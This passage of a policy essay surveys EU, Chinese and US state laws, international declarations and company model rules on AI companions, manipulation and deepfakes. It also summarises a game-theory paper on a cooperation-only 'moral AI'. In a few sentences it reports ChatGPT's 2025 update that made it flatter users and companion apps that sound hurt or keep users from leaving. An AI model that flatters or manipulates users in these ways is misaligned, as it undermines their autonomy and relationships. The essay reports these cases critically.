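*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes another way a society could lose something even though everyone's tools behave well. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the paper's example, two cooperators earn 3 each and two cheats earn 1 each, while a cheat paired with a cooperator earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

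Some people in the model are selfish and always cheat when they can. The rest are conditional cooperators. They get satisfaction worth an extra 3 from mutual cooperation, so they prefer to cooperate when they expect the other person to do the same. Nobody can tell which type the other person is. With these payoffs, conditional cooperators risk cooperating only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40%, everyone cheats and earns 1.

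Ao and Wu then introduce a "moral AI", which acts for its user and can only cooperate. Others can see who uses it, so conditional cooperators know they can safely cooperate with users. Their formulas imply that 70% of conditional cooperators would adopt it. Selfish people would then earn 2.12 on average and conditional cooperators 1.31. Everyone would do better than before, but selfish people would gain most, because they can cheat users, whose AI can't cheat them back.

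The model assumes that the type of person who earns more becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore decline from 40% of the population towards one-sixth, at which point the moral AI no longer attracts anyone and cooperation ends. Without the AI, nobody would have cooperated at any stage, but conditional cooperators would have remained 40% of the population. Each person's values stay fixed in the model, so the decline reflects a change in the population's makeup rather than the corruption of anyone's values.

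The result depends on people having to deal with whomever they meet. Ao and Wu show that if people can refuse, both types may adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't use it. Both types then earn the same, but other outcomes are possible in which selfish people still earn more. The model also leaves out reputation, which in real life loses cheats a lot of business, and it provides no evidence that higher earnings spread selfishness. A modest practical lesson is that a company selling an AI agent that cannot cheat should also let the agent refuse to deal with those who can.

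### What longer studies would have to measure

Three weeks is too short to show whether a small effect grows, fades or stays the same. Most of these experiments also relied on what people said they felt or intended, and few researchers checked whether anyone later apologised or visited. Effects reported in early studies of a technology can also shrink in later ones. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* notes that later analyses of the supposed "brain drain" caused by a nearby smartphone often could not distinguish it from no effect. Only 21 of the 584 empirical papers it found on harms to thinking concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. Since the review looked only for harms, it can't show whether the benefits outweigh them.

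A better trial would last at least a year. Researchers could randomly assign people either an assistant trained to avoid flattery or their usual one, then count calls and visits and ask friends and relatives what had changed. The trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect half as large as the one Ibrahim and colleagues found. Afterwards, everyone could go without an assistant for a month to show whether any change lasted. The Indian writers could also go without autocomplete for a month.

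Trials of individuals would still miss losses that affect a whole group. If AI changes what a condolence letter means, it does so even for people who never use AI, so the treatment and control groups in an ordinary trial would look alike. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities. They could supply companion robots to 50 care homes, chosen at random from 100, and record how often relatives visited each home over three years. Staff could also note whether residents spent more or less time with one another. A fall in visits only in the homes with robots would be strong evidence of the replacement that *Antiqua et Nova* warned about, even if the residents said they were happy.

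## What laws, declarations and company rules protect

Legislators have acted without waiting for long trials. By December 2026, the European Union, China and several American states had laws about AI that imitates human companionship, and the largest AI companies had published rules for their own assistants. The laws with the heaviest penalties protect people from violations, such as fake nude pictures. Provisions on erosion mostly carry small fines or none.

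### What the EU forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans using AI to manipulate people in ways that do serious harm, to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, or to score people's conduct so that they suffer unjustified treatment. It also bans using AI to predict from personality alone that someone will commit a crime, to collect faces indiscriminately for recognition software, to infer people's religion or sexuality from their bodies, or to read emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only in a few kinds of cases. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the banned practices contradict the EU's values, beginning with human dignity.

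The ban on manipulation comes closest to the companion app that sounds hurt when its customer says goodbye. The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, gives the aim as stopping systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which is nearly Kant's formula. It lists four conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
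2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes them significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act bans the technique only if it also appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A company whose assistant learned to flatter by accident, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, could not defend itself just by showing that the flattery was unintended.

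The fourth condition, significant harm, is the hardest to meet. A Kantian would object if the app kept a woman talking for ten extra minutes, but no regulator would call that significant harm. Ten minutes every night comes to about 60 hours a year, and the Act's preamble counts harm that accumulates. The regulator would still have to show that the lost hours damaged, for example, her health or finances, and that the app caused this. The reason for such a high standard is that much advertising plays on people's feelings, and the penalty for a banned practice is severe. According to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), it can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure is the limit for smaller businesses. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €140,000.

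In 2026 the EU added two bans after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced nude pictures of real people without their consent. The Commission had concluded that Article 5 did not cover such systems, because they do not manipulate the people they depict. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the two bans. One forbids AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and the other forbids systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these rules if its system is meant to make such material, or if such output is foreseeable and repeatable and the company has not taken reasonable technical precautions. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

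Under the EU's ban on sexualised AI deepfakes, regulators don't have to show that the victim suffered or that anyone influenced her behaviour. In Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, the lawmaker Michael McNamara justifies the ban by saying that AI must never "humiliate, exploit or endanger people". His argument appeals to dignity, but it would support a much broader ban. For example, the nursing home staff who made a man with dementia appear to sing rude songs would probably not break this one, because such a video may not be sexually explicit.

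The bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) dates its start to 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office supervises assistants whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large platforms. National authorities supervise most of the rest, including small companion apps that run on another company's model. Governments were due to name these authorities by August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission had meanwhile used other digital laws against risks from generative AI,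 and opened a formal investigation in January 2026.

Since August, chatbots in the EU must also tell users that they are dealing with AI. This does little for the bus driver, who already knows that. The Act is more useful to the judge, because the bail program would probably count as high-risk. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be competent and aware of the temptation to trust it too much. This is one of the few places where the law tries to preserve human judgment, but the same amendments postponed these rules until December 2027.

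### Why companions are only under observation

The Commission has to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. For the first review it consulted governments and the public, and went through 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mostly on news reports. Several respondents raised AI companions, therapy chatbots and addictive design. The Commission answered that the worst cases probably fall under the existing bans and that it would monitor the others closely.

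This was a reasonable answer so soon after the bans took effect. But the method would have trouble finding erosion even if it were widespread. The Commission set aside risks that had not yet harmed anyone, and an incident needs a date and usually a victim. A newspaper can report that a boy faked a picture of a girl in his class, but it is unlikely to report that a widow's letters mean less to her than they would have ten years ago. If future reviews rely on the same kind of database, the additions to the list will continue to be mostly violations.

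### China's rules for humanlike services

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, go further. They cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. Duball describes them in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* as one of the first comprehensive national policies of this kind. They exempt work assistants, customer service and education, so they would probably not cover the program that writes the electrician's apologies.

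Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the rules article by article, and City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates them in full into Japanese. Three provisions matter most here. Article 8 forbids companies from indulging users so much that the users become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Article 10 forbids companies from making the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. Article 19 requires companies to provide an easy way out and forbids them from carrying on the conversation to obstruct a user who wants to leave. Article 19's ban fits the app that sounds hurt almost exactly, and an inspector would not need to prove harm.

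The first two describe the bus driver's problem better than anything in the AI Act, but they are harder to enforce. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users became slightly less satisfied with their social lives but saw people just as often. A regulator could decide either way on whether that counts as damage to their relationships. A company can also say that its robot is meant to supplement visits. To check that, inspectors would have to look at what the company rewards its designers for, such as hours of use.

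Article 6 of the rules encourages companionship for old people, and Article 15 calls for clear warnings and help. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have barred companies from imitating elderly users' relatives. The final text dropped this ban, so the rules would not stop a company from making the bus driver's robot act like his daughter. They are much stricter about children. No company may offer a minor a virtual partner or family member, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other humanlike services.

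Companies must also assess a service at launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service, complaints, training data and emergencies. It does not specifically cover whether users see less of their friends, which officials would need to know to enforce Article 8.

The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a breach, or commits a serious one, can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if someone's life or health is harmed. An app with 10,000 subscribers paying $10 a month earns $30,000 in nine days. The authorities can also shut the service down, which is a much more serious threat to the company.

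### American states and the legal person

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual damages if these are higher. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and requires operators to remind every user that the companion is not human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Duball notes that various other states have passed similar laws.

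Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares these two laws with the Chinese draft. She argues that the American approach treats AI as a neutral tool, lets adults choose what kind of artificial intimacy they want, and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach starts from users' vulnerability and the relationships around them. The contrast is fair for adults. If the bus driver lived in California, the state would place almost no restrictions on his robot unless he talked of killing himself or mistook it for a person.

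Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 also passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. The best reason for such laws is to keep companies responsible for their AI. If a company could register its chatbot as a person, it might let the chatbot take the blame for a fraud, and the victim would be suing something with no money. The laws are less convincing as a statement about moral standing. Courts treat companies as persons but don't suppose that they have feelings, and cruelty laws protect dogs even though they aren't legal persons. If a machine could one day suffer, a legislature could protect it from cruelty without changing these laws.

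### A treaty, a recommendation and a declaration

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must protect human dignity and individual autonomy, assess the risks of AI systems and consider whether to ban uses incompatible with human rights. They must also try to ensure that important questions about AI are discussed publicly. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June.

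The convention takes effect more than three months after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified in May 2026 but is not a member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* still listed only the EU's ratification at the beginning of September. Even if four more governments had ratified that month, the convention could not take effect before January 2027. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the convention may change little for companion apps there.

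In November 2021, 193 countries adopted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It is not legally binding, but it covers slow change more fully. It advises governments to study the psychological effects of long-term interaction with AI and the effects of translation programs and voice assistants on endangered languages. The trials of care homes and whole communities that would detect erosion would fit this advice, but the Recommendation doesn't oblige any government to fund them. It also advises governments to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands (the concern behind the argument over autonomous weapons), not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and not to grant AI legal personality.

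Campaigners produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) and ratified it in New Orleans in March. It has 33 principles under five themes, which the Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) lists as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and making companies accountable. The principles include labels for bots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives after certain grave harms. The backers include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser; trade unions; and evangelical leaders.

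The organisers' polling found that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and 77% supported a principle against companies exploiting children through emotional attachment. These were the two most popular principles, and few people would reject either as worded. A question that included a trade-off, such as slower medical research, would better measure how firmly people hold them. The list of backers is better evidence of an overlapping consensus, because people who agree on so little else endorsed specific demands. They may still disagree about particular cases. For example, a union and a church could both want to protect the human experience but disagree about whether a chatbot should discuss contraception with a 15-year-old girl.

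### What the companies promise

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to favour independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, so someone who asks for a piece of code need not be taught how to write it. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the user having other people to turn to. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them.

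OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, puts more weight on not steering people. The assistant must not pursue its own agenda, whether by manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts, and it should not flatter. In October 2025 OpenAI added a rule that the assistant should respect users' ties to the real world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Developers and users cannot switch this rule off.

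Both companies want users to reach their own conclusions. OpenAI mainly tells its assistant not to interfere with users' thinking, while Anthropic also asks Claude to encourage them to think for themselves. Neither document would do much about the electrician who has an assistant write his apologies. Refusing to write them would override a choice that both companies want to respect. Anthropic's warning sign concerns only what Claude conceals from him, so it doesn't apply when he hides something from his friends.

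A more basic weakness is that each company judges its own compliance and can rewrite its document at any time. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Publishing the rule still helped because it gave critics a standard that the company had accepted.

### Heavy penalties for narrow harms

| Instrument | Values named | What it forbids or opposes | Who must prove what | Penalty |
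|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation | Dignity, freedom, equality, democracy | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour | Regulator: the technique, the distortion, and significant harm or its likelihood | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, bans of 2026 | The same | Sexual images of real people without consent; child abuse material | Regulator: the maker intended this, or could foresee it and took too few precautions | The same |
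| China's rules | Dignity, mental health, real relationships, socialist core values | Indulgence that creates dependence; replacing social contact as a goal; obstructing exit | Regulator: the breach. Company: files a safety assessment | Up to 200,000 yuan; closure of the service |
| California | Users' safety, especially minors' | Companions without a suicide procedure or required notices | Injured user: the breach and the injury | $1,000 per violation, or damages if higher |
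| New York | Users' safety | The same, with reminders for every user | Attorney general: the missing procedure or notice | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Council of Europe convention | Human rights, dignity, autonomy | No practice by name | Governments report on what they have done | None; not in force |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Human rights, dignity, diversity | Social scoring, mass surveillance, legal personality for AI | Nobody | None |
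| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Human control, human experience, liberty | Exploiting children's attachment; legal personhood for AI | Nobody | None, but calls for criminal liability |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents | Autonomy, independent thinking | Manipulation and flattery | The company judges itself | None |

The largest fines apply to the harms that are easiest to attribute to someone. This is partly right, since a government that can fine a company 7% of its turnover should have to show what the company did and to whom. But it leaves a gap when no one in particular caused the loss. None of these instruments covers AI-written condolence letters, for example. The EU now requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, but the mark is lost when a friend copies the words onto a card, and most people would not want the law to regulate what they write there.

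Of the laws in force, only the Chinese rules plainly forbid a company to weaken its users' relationships, and even those rules apply to each user separately. If every family in a town visited its older relatives a little less because each of them had a companion robot, perhaps no single case would be serious enough for an inspector to act on.

### Banning practices or requiring assessment

One remedy would be to ban more practices by name. Bans come closest to the clear definition that McCarthy asked Weizenbaum for. They also suit foundational values, because a company cannot justify a banned practice by pointing to benefits elsewhere. And they protect people who would do badly in a public debate. It was clear without a consultation, for example, that a schoolgirl should not have to put up with faked nude pictures.

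The other remedy is to make companies and governments look for problems and discuss what they find. Legislators can ban only what they can describe, and their 2024 list of banned practices missed one that caused an international scandal two years later. Erosion may not involve any specific practice they could describe. The Council of Europe's convention and UNESCO's Recommendation rely mainly on assessment and public debate, and China's 2026 ethics review rules take a similar approach. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that these rules turn abstract principles into steps that officials can check. Some organisations must set up ethics committees, and certain projects that affect people's behaviour or emotions need an expert review.

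Assessment is a weak safeguard because a company can find that its robot reduces family visits, record the finding and keep selling the robot. Assessment also costs money. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft rules could impose significant new burdens on companies, and paperwork is usually hardest for small ones. Public deliberation takes time, and people may be used to the technology before the debate is over.

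The two approaches work better in sequence. A law could require makers of care robots to record visits to a sample of homes. If visits fell by more than a stated amount, the makers would have to stop supplying new homes until a public body had investigated. The EU's annual review already provides the outline of such a system, but nobody is required to measure slow changes, so the EU has little to act on except scandals.

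Critics can fairly ask what counts as "significant harm" or as indulging a user too much. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, fault the Chinese rules for defining terms loosely, leaving it unclear which companies they bind, and sorting vulnerable people by a single standard. They suggest combining a general definition with a list of examples, and taking users' mental condition into account. Much ordinary law handles vagueness with general definitions and examples. Nobody can define careless driving completely, but drivers know that it includes reading a newspaper at the wheel. Companies can satisfy more precise rules without changing anything that matters. A rule requiring a pop-up every two hours is clear, but people will quickly dismiss the pop-up.

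A vague rule does more damage when the penalty is high and the official who interprets it answers to nobody. A small company facing an unclear rule and a ruinous fine may withdraw a harmless product. That is a good reason to reserve the largest penalties for the clearest bans, as the EU mostly does, and to enforce vaguer rules by first ordering the company to change its product.

**Paternalism.** Adults may want a chatbot that always agrees with them, and may think their friendships are their own business. Rules about disclosure, hidden techniques and easy exit withstand this objection because they help people do what they have decided to do. The ban on designing a chatbot with the goal of replacing social contact is harder to defend. Its supporters can argue that it restricts the seller and not the user, as limits on moneylenders do, that the product may have created the user's preference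 for it, and that users' families and neighbours also have a stake. These arguments have merit, but they depend on the harm being real, and trials so far have found small effects on adults over a few weeks. That evidence would support warnings and a duty to measure the effects, but it does not yet support taking a companion chatbot away from an adult who likes it.

**Laws on AI can also protect one culture's values.** The Article 8 that protects users' relationships also forbids content that violates "socialist core values", promotes what officials call historical nihilism or supports illegal religious activity. An AI companion therefore may not help a user question the Communist Party's account of history. The AI Act can spread European values abroad, because foreign companies must follow it to serve European customers and may find it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere.

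The EU, China, California and New York all require some companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, though in different circumstances. The EU and China also both forbid harmful manipulation. These governments arrived at similar rules from different philosophies, which is a reason to doubt that such rules merely export Western individualism or merely serve the Chinese state.

The protections in the Chinese rules do not make up for the censorship. The rules forbid verbal abuse that harms a user's dignity, but a user who thinks the state has wronged him cannot count on an independent court, and his chatbot may not help him write the complaint if officials class it as subversive. Foreign legislators could copy Article 19, on letting people leave, without copying either problem. Article 8 needs more care, because a ban on damaging relationships gives officials a say in which relationships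 are healthy. A government could use that against a teenager who has told only her chatbot that she is gay.
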